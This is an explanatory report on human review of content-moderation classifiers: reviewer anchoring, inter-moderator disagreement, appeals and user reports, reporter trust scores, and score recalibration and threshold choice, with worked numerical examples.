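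Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent. A form that requires a reason for every overturned decision may have a similar effect on moderators.

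A week before the task, some participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who were sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. This result may not carry over to moderation. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so e was 57%, and at that rate catching errors matters more than leaving correct labels alone. With a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, sceptics could wrongly reject more additional correct labels than the additional errors they catch. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three correct ones. The experiment measured how well people correct a machine, but it had no group without suggestions, so it couldn't measure how much the suggestions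 influenced them.

A suggestion can also counteract a reviewer's own bias. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge disputes between merchants and customers. Half saw suggestions that the researchers attributed to AI but had prepared from real moderators' judgements. The suggestions weakened most of the participants' biases in favour of the more powerful side, but strengthened one and introduced another.

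### When moderators disagree with each other

We can call an overturned label wrong only if we have a right answer to compare it with. For borderline posts, the nearest substitute is the decision most of the community's moderators would make. Individual moderators disagree with that decision fairly often, even when they have the same written rules.

When they wrote *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) knew of only two studies that had directly measured disagreement between moderators. In each, moderators reviewed old comments from one large Reddit discussion community. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments in one study and 13% in the other. The moderators' answers differed from what had actually happened to the comments in 28% and 26% of cases, respectively.

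Suppose, as a rough approximation, that all moderators depart from the majority view equally often and independently of each other. A disagreement rate of 13% then means each moderator departs from the majority on about 7% of posts, and a rate of 23% means about 13%. If a classifier departs from the majority on 100 of 1,000 posts, a moderator with the 7% rate who judged all 1,000 afresh would reduce that to about 70, but one with the 13% rate would increase it to about 130. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than the comments in these studies, but a single moderator's decision is still a weak standard for correcting a good classifier.

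On the same assumptions, a majority vote in which two moderators judge each post and a third breaks ties would cut the error rate from 13% to about 5%. The gain would be smaller in practice because moderators tend to find the same posts difficult. Voting would also more than double the work, and most volunteer teams have no time to spare. Koshy and colleagues therefore built Venire, a system that looks for the posts on which a panel is most likely to change the outcome.

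Venire's model learns from a community's moderation log, which records who decided each case. For a new post, it predicts how each moderator on the team would rule. The average of these predictions, M, estimates the share who would remove the post. In the most successful version, the system waits for one moderator's decision and calculates

priority = |first decision − M|,

where the first decision is 1 for removal and 0 for approval. If a moderator approves a post that the model expects 80% of the team to remove, the priority is 0.8. If the moderator removes it, the priority is 0.2. The posts with the highest priorities go to a second moderator, and to a third if the first two disagree.

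Koshy and colleagues simulated this on 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each rated for toxicity by five crowdworkers. Sending just over 30% of the test comments to a panel brought final decisions about as close to the five-person majority as sending all of them. In a second, more realistic test, crowdworkers applied a real rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The model had only 3,280 training comments with one label each, much as it would in a real moderation log. In this test, about 60% of the comments had to go to a panel for the same benefit.

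In the simulations, sending panels the posts on which the model predicted the most disagreement within the team exposed more disagreements than choosing posts at random, but it barely made decisions more consistent. When a team is split almost evenly, a second or third opinion is nearly as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. Panels are most useful when one moderator has made an unusual decision about a post on which most of the others would agree. Divided cases may still be worth discussing, since several moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed said such cases could lead a team to clarify its rules.

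Six moderators from other Reddit communities then tried Venire on real r/ChangeMyView comments while thinking aloud. Most started a panel when the model's prediction differed from their own view. Venire hides colleagues' votes until a moderator has voted, but it lets the moderator see the model's predictions of those votes first. Three of the six said the predictions did not affect their own decisions to remove or approve, but Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest people may not notice when a suggestion influences them. Venire has had no live trial, so its effect on waiting times and workload is unknown.

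### Blind first judgements and escalation

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to hide the machine's decision until the reviewer has made one. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta does this when reviewing conversations between customers and businesses' AI agents. A language model and a person label each conversation independently. If they agree, their label stands. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the model's reasoning and makes the final decision.

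For each of two agents, this procedure was right 82% of the time about whether the customer's task had been completed. For the first agent, the model alone was right 76% of the time and people alone 68%. For the second, both figures were 75%. The model and the reviewers evidently made different mistakes, so comparing their judgments exposed errors on both sides.

The reviewers were production staff at a large platform, so the result is more relevant to professional moderation than the crowdworker experiments are. But they were not judging harmful posts, and Luo and Gao report no confidence intervals. They also compared whole procedures, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from hiding the model's label and how much from sending hard cases to better reviewers.

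Escalating disagreements to a stronger reviewer cannot catch mistakes that the person and the machine share. If each is wrong on 10% of posts, independently of the other, they disagree on 18% of posts and are both wrong on 1%. They will be wrong together more often if they have learned the same misreading of a policy, or if the person can see the machine's label.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variation for Google. If a person and a language model disagree and the model is confident enough, one or more additional people review the post. The majority of the human votes decides the outcome, and the model has no vote.

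### Highlighting what to look at

Some tools show reviewers where to look, which reveals part of the machine's output but can keep them from missing something. Two studies tested this on professional reviewers at Google.

Thomas and colleagues had a language model highlight keywords for reviewers working on a live queue, and the reviewers' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The reviewers had opted in, and the researchers compared their work before and after the highlighting was introduced, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or enthusiasm. Thomas and colleagues also warn that this kind of help can bias people towards agreeing with the model.

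Video is a harder problem because reviewers rarely have time to watch everything, and a violation may last only a few seconds. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested two designs. The first drew a graph along the video's timeline that peaked where a classifier suspected a violation. The second marked specific segments, each with the policy it might break, and let reviewers accept or reject them. For each video, the researchers compared the decisions of two reviewers from a pool of 400 generalists with that of an expert from a pool of 150. The experts had no productivity targets and could take longer.

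On ordinary traffic, the graph raised precision by 9.8% and recall by 1.4% relative to reviews without hints. Adding the marked segments raised them by a further 10.0% and 5.6%. Among videos that had hints, the segments cut disagreement by about a third compared with the graph alone. These are relative changes, so if precision had started at 60%, a 10% gain would have raised it to 66%.

The researchers looked for signs that reviewers were accepting the hints without checking them. They had tuned the system so that at least 40% of the marked segments should be right, and reviewers accepted 35%. A rate far above 40% would have suggested that people were not checking. Also, 56% of the segments that reviewers submitted did not overlap with any hint, so they were still finding violations on their own. Both figures are reassuring, though an average acceptance rate can look right even if people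 accept some wrong hints and reject some right ones.

The extra labels also improved the classifier. Within three months of the first design's introduction, reviewers had supplied 12% to 13% more examples of violations in three policy areas, and a combined measure of the classifier's precision and recall rose by 5% to 9%. Deodhar and colleagues measured this improvement on labels from reviewers who had not seen the marked segments, which avoids the inflation that Schroeder and colleagues found.

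### Explaining why a post may be harmful

Highlighting part of a post cannot explain harm that is only implied. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested short written explanations of which group a post targets and what stereotype it implies, or of why a post that looks offensive is harmless. They asked 454 crowdworkers to choose one of four actions, from allowing a post to blocking it, for each of 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten only looked toxic. Each participant saw either no explanation, only the name of the targeted group, explanations written by the language model GPT-3.5, or explanations written by two of the researchers.

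| Kind of post | No explanation | Written by GPT-3.5 | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 44.1% | 46.5% | 51.3% |
| Harmless but looks toxic | 56.0% | 53.9% | 63.7% |
| Easy | 85.4% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| All posts | 61.8% | 61.8% | 66.5% |

Explanations written by experts raised people's accuracy in judging posts by 4.7 points overall, while GPT-3.5's explanations made no difference. GPT-3.5's explanations were right for only 60% of the subtly toxic posts, and the wrong ones misled people. For example, GPT-3.5 explained a joke implying that people from Alabama marry their relatives as a harmless comparison of two websites. Only 40% of the people who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55% of those who had no explanation.

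The figures for expert-written explanations are probably close to the best that such explanations can achieve, because the experts knew the right answer when they wrote them. The figures for machine-written explanations are out of date. GPT-4, released in 2023, already explained 80% of the subtly toxic posts correctly. Better models should mislead people less often, but an explanation also argues for a particular decision, so it can anchor a reviewer as a bare label does. Explanations also take time to read. People spent about 15 seconds on a post with an explanation, compared with 11 seconds without one, which is a reason to show explanations only for difficult posts when the queue is busy.

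### Auditing the reviewers

A platform can only apply the condition for a gain if it knows roughly how often its reviewers are wrong. The cheapest check is to have several people review the same posts and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who each call 90% of posts harmless at random will agree on 82% of them. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

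If those two reviewers agree on 90% of posts, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, suggest calculating kappa separately for each question on a review form. In their demonstration with synthetic data, one question had a kappa of 0.65 and another had 0.09, which may mean the second was badly worded. They also suggest comparing reviewers who can see earlier verdicts with reviewers who cannot, to measure anchoring within a platform's own team. They did not test whether such audits improve reviews.

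High agreement does not show that reviewers are right. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five people endorsed rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted the suggestions in advance. A team that sees the classifier's labels may have a high kappa only because everyone is following the classifier. To measure accuracy, a platform needs posts whose correct labels experts have settled independently.

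Luo and Gao describe how Meta mixes such test items into the normal queue without telling reviewers. Testing every two weeks led managers to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. When accuracy fell below an acceptable level, Meta investigated, and on one product the share of failed conversations that reviewers caught recovered from 58% to 80%. Meta was responding to particular problems and had no comparison group, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway.

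Meta's audits also found that the language model assisting its reviewers was no better than chance at detecting failures caused by the AI agent's own limitations. The model had been in use for more than a year before auditors first compared its output with independently checked labels from live traffic. Its component-level scores had looked acceptable, and the reviewers had been making up for its mistakes.

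After several months of improvement and then a plateau, the reviewers' labels no longer differed from the auditors' on any measure. Luo and Gao conclude that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, and that nobody should report a figure for it after that point. They do not take the agreement to mean that the reviewers had become perfect.

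## Appeals, user reports and false-positive reports

Moderators judge the posts in their queue. Users choose what to complain about, so they can point out errors in posts that would never enter the queue, but only errors that somebody notices and cares about. Authors notice when a platform takes down their posts, and readers notice posts that upset them, but hardly anyone complains about a harmful post if all its readers liked it.

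### Who appeals

Most appeals come from people whose own posts or accounts a platform has penalised, according to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association. These people usually believe they broke no rule, and deliberate rule-breakers rarely appeal. Appeals are therefore a good place to look for false positives.

Appeals from people who reported a post and saw it stay up can expose misses, but they are rare. According to Automattic's *Report Appeals*, its social network Tumblr approved 3,255 of 7,656 appeals from users about their own content or accounts in the first half of 2025, or 52% excluding duplicates. In the second half, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, Tumblr approved one of the 153 appeals it received from people who had reported something. Another 144 did not contest an earlier decision.

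An outside appeals body can find more misses. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed platforms' decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The share ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. These platforms evidently miss some hate speech even after a user reports it. But we can't use the 70% to estimate how much they miss, because the centre received only about 24,000 complaints of all kinds that year, according to Courthouse News, and complainants chose which cases to pursue.

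### Reversal rates and error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to contest moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in the first two years and platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the large platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. Among the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, platforms wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39.1%. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. These totals cover every kind of rule, including those on what people may sell, so they are only a rough guide to reversal rates for hate and harassment decisions.

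It is tempting to conclude that 39.1% of all moderation decisions were wrong. That would follow only if people were equally likely to appeal whether the platform had been right or wrong. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal, and b the share of rightly removed posts whose authors appeal. If the platform judges every appeal correctly,

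reversal rate = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b).

The reversal rate equals e only when a and b are the same. If wronged authors appeal more often, it is higher than e.

TikTok reverses 46.2% of the decisions that users appeal, but its overall error rate appears to be much lower. Later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights, which implies that 2.4% were wrong. At that rate, a million removals would include 24,000 errors. Suppose users appealed 12,000 of those errors and 14,000 of the 976,000 correct removals. If TikTok reversed only the errors, it would reverse 12,000 of the 26,000 appealed decisions, or 46.2%.

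For this to work, though, authors whose posts were wrongly removed must be about 35 times as likely to appeal as those whose posts were correctly removed. Part of the gap may arise because the appeals also cover decisions that people made. The 2.4% may also be too low. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report* (2023) treated the outcomes of appeals as the relevant measure of its automated removals. If a platform counts only successful appeals as errors, it treats every wrong removal that the author doesn't appeal as correct. Dividing successful appeals by all removals therefore underestimates the error rate, while dividing them by all appeals usually overestimates it. To find out where the rate lies between these two figures, the platform has to review a random sample of its removals.

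The reversal rate also depends on how easy it is to appeal. TSPA notes that a one-click form attracts many more appeals, including ones with little chance of success. In the example above, if 28,000 rightly penalised authors appealed instead of 14,000, the reversal rate would fall from 46.2% to 30% with no change in the classifier. So YouTube's low rate is not evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok.

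### Learning from appeals

A successful appeal can give the classifier a false positive to learn from. But before adding the post to the training data, the platform needs to know why it reversed the decision.

TSPA describes two cases in which an overturned decision may have been right originally. Platforms can judge an appeal under the current policy, even if the policy has changed since the removal. The new label is then suitable for training, but the reversal shouldn't count as an error against the old classifier. People also appeal after correcting the content, in which case "harmless" describes only the corrected version. If a platform stores that label with the old text, it trains the classifier on a mislabeled example.

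Some rulings are useless as training labels because they involve no judgement of the post. When a platform fails to send the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe decides in the user's favour by default, and it says this happens in a large number of cases. Such default decisions may help explain why, by Maynard's count, 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform.

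Appeals can also repeat the original mistake. Many platforms use the same tools and procedures for appeals as for first reviews. This keeps decisions consistent but gives reviewers no new information. The person who wrote the post often has such information, for example that it quotes an insult to condemn it. In a preliminary finding, the European Commission criticised Meta for making it hard for users to explain their disagreement or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law.

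Even if every appeal is judged correctly, successful appeals against removals contain only harmless posts. A classifier retrained only on these would learn to lower its scores for everything that resembles a disputed post. The platform also needs to include rejected appeals and ordinary removals that people have confirmed. Gao and colleagues' Pinterest test illustrates the risk of leaving these out, since a model retrained only on its own mistakes began to rank items backwards.

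### What readers' reports add

In the running example, the classifier missed 200 harmful posts. Suppose readers report 60 of these, along with 1% of the harmless unflagged posts, or about 980. Only 6% of the reports are right, but moderators find one miss for every 17 reports they read, compared with one for every 490 posts in a random sample. Reports are therefore an efficient way to find misses, but they can't be used on their own to estimate the total, because the other 140 misses go unreported.

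Readers may report a harmless post because they dislike the opinion or the author, misunderstand a joke, or have agreed with others to report someone. *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale on an Information-Sharing Platform* (2020) claims that platforms suffer from too many toxicity reports, not too few. It offers no data for this, and its moderation scheme works only if at least one reliable reader marks each toxic message. That condition is likely to fail in a closed group whose members all enjoy abusing the same people. A post without reports may be harmless, or it may have had few readers or only readers who sympathized with it.

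The number of reports also depends on how easy the reporting form is to reach. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission gave Meta four months to simplify reporting and appeals on Facebook and Instagram. People in the EU will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Reports will probably increase, even if the amount of illegal content stays the same. A classifier that uses report counts to set its scores would then need adjustment.

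### How a false-positive report reaches ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on the English Wikipedia, is an unusually open example of learning from users' complaints. A neural network scores each edit, and the bot reverts those that score above a threshold. Although the bot targets vandalism rather than hate or harassment, its developers faced the same problem of measuring and correcting wrong removals.

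An editor who thinks the bot made a mistake can undo the revert and file a report. According to Wikipedia's documentation of the bot's programming interface, the report may turn out to be invalid, point to a software bug, or go to a review interface, where volunteers judge the edit. After review, the edit may enter the dataset as constructive or stay out. It may also enter as vandalism, which confirms the bot's decision.

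Reports are good at revealing *kinds* of error. In Wikipedia's ClueBot NG trial discussion, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a developer traced one wrong revert to the bot's failure to recognise HTML colour codes. In another case, the bot restored vandalism that a person had just removed. The developer explained that the dataset contained few or no examples of people undoing vandalism, and expected such errors to disappear once the review interface had supplied enough edits to train on.

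The developers defined the false-positive rate as the share of legitimate edits that the bot classifies as vandalism. They measured it by running the bot on randomly chosen edits that people had checked and that the bot had not trained on, rather than by counting reports. During the trial, an editor whom the bot had wrongly reverted objected that the reporting procedure would put off newcomers, and admitted to having ignored it. Unreported errors like this one would have made a rate based on reports too low, though it could also have been too high because some people reported reverts that turned out to be correct. The random sample avoided both problems because it did not depend on reports.

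The developer first set the target false-positive rate at 0.5%, then lowered it to 0.25%. At that rate, the bot was expected to catch more than half of all vandalism. Even 0.25% alarmed some editors. One calculated that if 10% of edits were vandalism and the bot caught 60% of them, 3.6% of its reverts would be wrong, or one in 28. At 2,500 reverts a day, that meant undoing 90 good edits, mostly from newcomers who might never return. The 0.25% and 3.6% figures describe the same performance, because the developer divided the errors by all good edits and the critics divided them by all reverts.

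On 29 November 2010 the developer raised the threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. At the new setting, the bot made no errors on the 963 good edits in the test set. But with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, which is above the old target. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take about 10,000 good edits to see ten mistakes.

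### Users, AI and moderators on the same comments

Having every user review every post would remove the bias from who chooses to complain, but users and moderators might still disagree. Barnoy (2026) tested this in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, using real comments from the US news portal AOL. OpenWeb, which runs AOL's comment sections, asked registered users to judge ten comments, two each for violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual explicitness and doxxing (exposing someone's private information). The 863 participants saw only the text and made 8,588 decisions to keep or remove a comment.

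Barnoy compared these with what had happened to the comments on the site. OpenWeb's AI system had either published each comment immediately, subject to a later human check, or held it for approval. A paid moderator then made the final decision. The table includes the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side left comments up. Kappa is Cohen's kappa, for two raters.

| Comparison | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
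|---|---|---|---|
| Users and AI | 64.7% | 56.4% | 0.19 |
| Users and moderators | 54.3% | 50.0% | 0.09 |
| AI and moderators | 60% (6 of 10 comments) | 50% | 0.20 |

Users agreed more with the AI than with the moderators, largely because users and the AI were both lenient. Users wanted to keep 66% of the comments and the AI published seven of the ten, while the moderators approved only five. Users' agreement with either was little better than chance. The AI and the moderators disagreed about both hate-speech comments, one sexual comment and one case of doxxing.

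The results by category are fragile because each category had only two comments, and users lacked context that might have changed their minds. The reasons they gave are more informative. When users decided to keep a comment, 38% of the time they thought it wasn't toxic, and another 35% of the time they thought it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. A platform that records both as "harmless" can't distinguish a wrong score from a threshold that users find too strict.

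Reasons for removal were unreliable in another way. When users named one of the five categories, they chose the researchers' category only 61% of the time. A user may therefore correctly report that a comment breaks the rules but name the wrong rule, so a platform that trains separate scores for threats and hate speech should have someone check the category too.

### Deciding whose reports to trust

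A platform that can't check every report can give more weight to people who have been right before. The right weight depends on how much more often a person reports harmful posts than harmless ones. Suppose someone reports 30% of the harmful posts they see and 1% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 30. If 1% of posts are harmful, the odds that a given post is harmful are 1 to 99 before anyone reports it. This person's report raises the odds to 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%. A second report from an equally reliable person raises them to 900 to 99, or about 90%. A report from someone who reports 20% of all posts, whether harmful or not, doesn't change the odds.

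The second report counts this much only if the two people acted independently. Five hundred reports prompted by the same call to report a post provide little more evidence than one report.

To estimate anyone's reliability, the platform also needs a standard to compare them with. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, used the classifier itself. They worked at the bank JP Morgan and had office documents in mind, where each document goes to one person and no majority vote is possible. Their trust score was

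trust = times the classifier agreed with the user / labels the user supplied.

After each round, the classifier learned only from users whose trust was above a cut-off. The researchers simulated teams of five, using newsgroup emails and Reuters news articles. Reliable users always gave the right label, "noisy" users answered at random, and "confused" users made the same mistakes every time. Each trial had ten stages, and the researchers repeated it 100 times.

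One noisy user in five did almost no damage, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Filtering users clearly helped only when four of the five were noisy, and then only on the Reuters articles. One confused user did substantial damage, because the classifier learned the repeated mistake. In this case, accepting only users with above-average trust worked as well on the Reuters articles as knowing in advance who was reliable.

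On the newsgroup emails, using trust scores gave worse results in a few trials than trusting everyone. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that the classifier's early mistakes made it disagree with reliable users, which lowered their trust scores. It would then have stopped learning from the people who could have corrected it, and the mistakes would have persisted.

In moderation, the same mechanism could discard correct feedback from a minority. Suppose a classifier labels a slur as hateful even when members of the targeted group use it in a friendly way with each other. Members who correct it are right every time, but their labels differ from the classifier's on 30% of the posts they review, so their trust is 0.70. If the average is 0.80, the system discards all their corrections, including those on other subjects. Someone who accepts every decision without reading the post has a perfect score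 of 1. The formula can't distinguish confused users from users who correctly identify the classifier's errors, because both groups' labels consistently differ from the classifier's.

A trust score that measures how often users agree with moderators assumes that the moderators are right. The average user in Barnoy's study matched the moderators on 55% of comments, so such a score would rate most users as barely better than chance, regardless of who was right.

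Under the Digital Services Act, platforms can suspend users who repeatedly submit manifestly unfounded complaints. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them at YouTube, compared with 438 for manifestly unfounded reports of illegal content. A complaint can fail without being manifestly unfounded, and many of these users may well have abused the system. But the platform judges both the complaint and the person who made it, so if it consistently misreads a group's posts, members of that group can build up a record of unfounded complaints even when their complaints are correct.

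A fairer trust score would compare users' reports with judgments made by independent experts, including people who know the community concerned, without seeing the classifier's label. It would keep separate scores for separate subjects, so that a poor record on spam did not lower a user's score on slurs. Moderators would still review a random sample of reports from users with low scores, because those users would otherwise have no way to show that the system had misjudged them.

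## Using corrections to adjust scores and thresholds

Once a platform has corrections it trusts, the easiest way to use them is to adjust the classifier's scores, which requires no access to the model's weights. If reviewers find that only 60% of the posts scored around 0.9 are harmful, the platform can treat a score of 0.9 as a 60% chance that the post is harmful.

### Recalibrating the scores

The standard adjustment, called logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, is

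p′ = σ(a × logit(p) + b).

Here p is the old score and p′ is the new one. The function logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) turns a score into log-odds, which are 0 when the score is 0.5, and σ turns log-odds back into a score. A value of a between 0 and 1 moves scores toward 0.5, and a negative b lowers them all. If a is 0.5 and b is −1, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.62 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.27.

The platform fits a and b on corrected posts that the classifier did not train on, choosing the values that give the lowest log loss. Log loss is the average of −ln(p′) for harmful posts and −ln(1 − p′) for harmless ones, so confident mistakes increase it the most. The posts should have the same mix as normal traffic, because a curve fitted only to flagged posts may be wrong for the rest.

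A simpler version, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by one number, T, and leaves out b. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes fitting both versions in the same way. Temperature scaling never changes a score of 0.5, so it can't fix a classifier whose scores are all too high. For one model that revises computer code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.22 after temperature scaling and 0.04 after Platt scaling.

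Isotonic regression replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps that never go down. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), it can correct more complicated errors but needs more labelled data. Any fitted curve goes out of date when the scores drift, so a platform has to refit it from time to time.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts posts into groups by score, compares each group's average score with its actual share of harmful posts, and averages the gaps:

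ECE = Σ (posts in group / all posts) × |average score − share harmful|.

Suppose half of the posts score 0.9 and 60% of them are harmful, while the other half score 0.2 and 10% are harmful. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.2.

A calibrated score can still be useless for finding harmful posts, and ECE does not show this. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), does. It splits into three parts:

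Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, can be split into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution measures how well the scores separate posts with high and low rates of harm, and uncertainty depends only on the overall rate of harm. Recalibration reduces calibration error but barely changes resolution.

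Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show the difference on question-answering data. They trained a small scorer to predict whether a language model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.22, and its Brier score was no better than that of a constant guess. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, without changing the order of the answers. The language model's stated confidence had a much lower ECE than the unscaled scorer, at 0.07, but no threshold on it could select a set of answers that was 95% correct. A threshold on the scorer's output could select 62% of all answers at that accuracy.

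### How well calibrated current models are

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.13 to 0.37. Fitting one temperature per model on half the items cut the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62.

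The models' decisions stayed the same. One model still flagged 85% of harmless items and another still missed 54% of harmful ones. Hu did not fit an offset b, which could have changed these decisions by moving scores across 0.5.

Hu's models are small and fairly old, but newer ones also need checking. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, found that Jev had an ECE of 0.03 on one moderation dataset and 0.18 on another, while OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna had ECEs of 0.10 and 0.30. A vendor's claim that its scores are calibrated is therefore weak evidence that they are calibrated for a particular platform's posts.

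Some methods need no corrections. One is contextual calibration, which estimates a model's bias by giving it an empty input. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that, for models built specifically for moderation, contextual calibration worked better than temperature scaling on users' prompts but worse on models' responses.

ECE is harder to interpret when reviewers disagree, because it normally treats the majority label as the truth. A comment that three of five people call severe counts the same as one that all five call severe. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) instead measured how closely a model predicted the split among raters. They used 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each rated by five crowdworkers. The raters were unanimous on only 4.1% of the comments.

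Temperature scaling closed 50% of the gap between the model's predictions and the best achievable score. A 12-parameter adjustment fitted to how raters split on each comment closed 67%, and also retraining the model on those splits raised this to 70%. The 12-parameter adjustment worked almost as well with one label per comment, which is all that most moderation logs contain. The gains were smaller on a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, where temperature scaling closed 27% of the gap, more than the 22% closed by the 12-parameter adjustment.

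### Learning from logged decisions

A log may record only whether the system's decision was right. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, simulated such a log with a small language model that sorted bank customers' messages into ten categories. Fitting one temperature to 5,000 logged outcomes cut the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 and left accuracy at 85.1%. Fitting it to 500 outcomes cut the ECE to 0.023, so a small community could probably collect enough corrections for this method.

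Yuan also tried updating the model itself. Training only on decisions that people had confirmed raised accuracy to 90.5% but also raised the ECE to 0.078. A method that also learned from the rejected decisions reached 93.1% accuracy with an ECE of 0.025. This is good evidence for logging both confirmations and reversals, although the feedback was simulated and did not concern harmful posts.

Wrong corrections distort the scores in a predictable way. If a share f of the feedback is reversed at random, then

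observed share right = f + (1 − 2f) × true share right.

When 10% of the feedback is reversed, decisions that are right 80% of the time appear to be right 74% of the time. A platform that knows what share of feedback is reversed can calculate the true share of right decisions from the apparent one. In Yuan's test with 20% of outcomes reversed, this correction cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.164 to 0.051.

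Reviewers who see the classifier's label tend to anchor on it, so their mistakes lean towards that label rather than falling at random. Recalibrating on their corrections would leave the scores too extreme, so the platform should fit the calibration curve to judgements from reviewers who have not seen the label.

### Adjusting for a different rate of harm

A classifier can be well calibrated in one place and badly calibrated in another simply because harmful posts are rarer there. If harmful posts look the same in both places, and so do harmless ones, the platform can correct for this without any new labels on individual posts:

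new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

The prior odds are the odds that a post is harmful before anyone looks at it. Suppose a classifier was trained on data where 10% of posts were harmful, and a platform now uses it where 1% are. The prior odds have fallen from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and dividing those by 11 gives odds of about 0.36, or a probability of about 0.27. In the recalibration formula, this is the same as setting a to 1 and b to about −2.4.

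The adjustment matters a great deal for models tested on balanced datasets. If a score of 0.9 correctly indicated a 90% probability of harm on Hu's dataset, where half the items are harmful, the same score would indicate only about a 20% probability on Bluesky, where Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7% of random posts were harmful.

The platform needs a random audit to estimate the new base rate. The formula fails if the posts themselves have changed, for example because people have adopted new slang. Alves and Vermeersch saw both kinds of change when they moved their scorer to new question sets. The share of correct answers fell from 81% to 65%, and precision at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.95 to 0.88. The scorer also became worse at ranking answers, which adjusting for the base rate could not fix.

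A cruder method uses only the order of the scores. If an audit finds that 1% of posts are harmful, the platform flags the 1% with the highest scores. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses this method to compare classifiers on equal terms. The number of flags then equals the number of harmful posts, so there are as many false positives as misses. This is reasonable only if the platform considers the two errors about equally bad.

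### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

If the platform can say how much worse one error is than the other, the threshold follows from the calibrated score p. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful post and F the cost of removing a harmless one. Leaving a post up costs p × M on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × F. Removal is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If missing harmful content and wrongly removing acceptable content are equally bad, the threshold for removal is a probability of 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold falls to about 0.09. If a wrong removal is nine times as bad as a miss, it rises to 0.9. Corrections can show whether the classifier's probabilities are accurate, but how to weigh the two errors is a policy choice.

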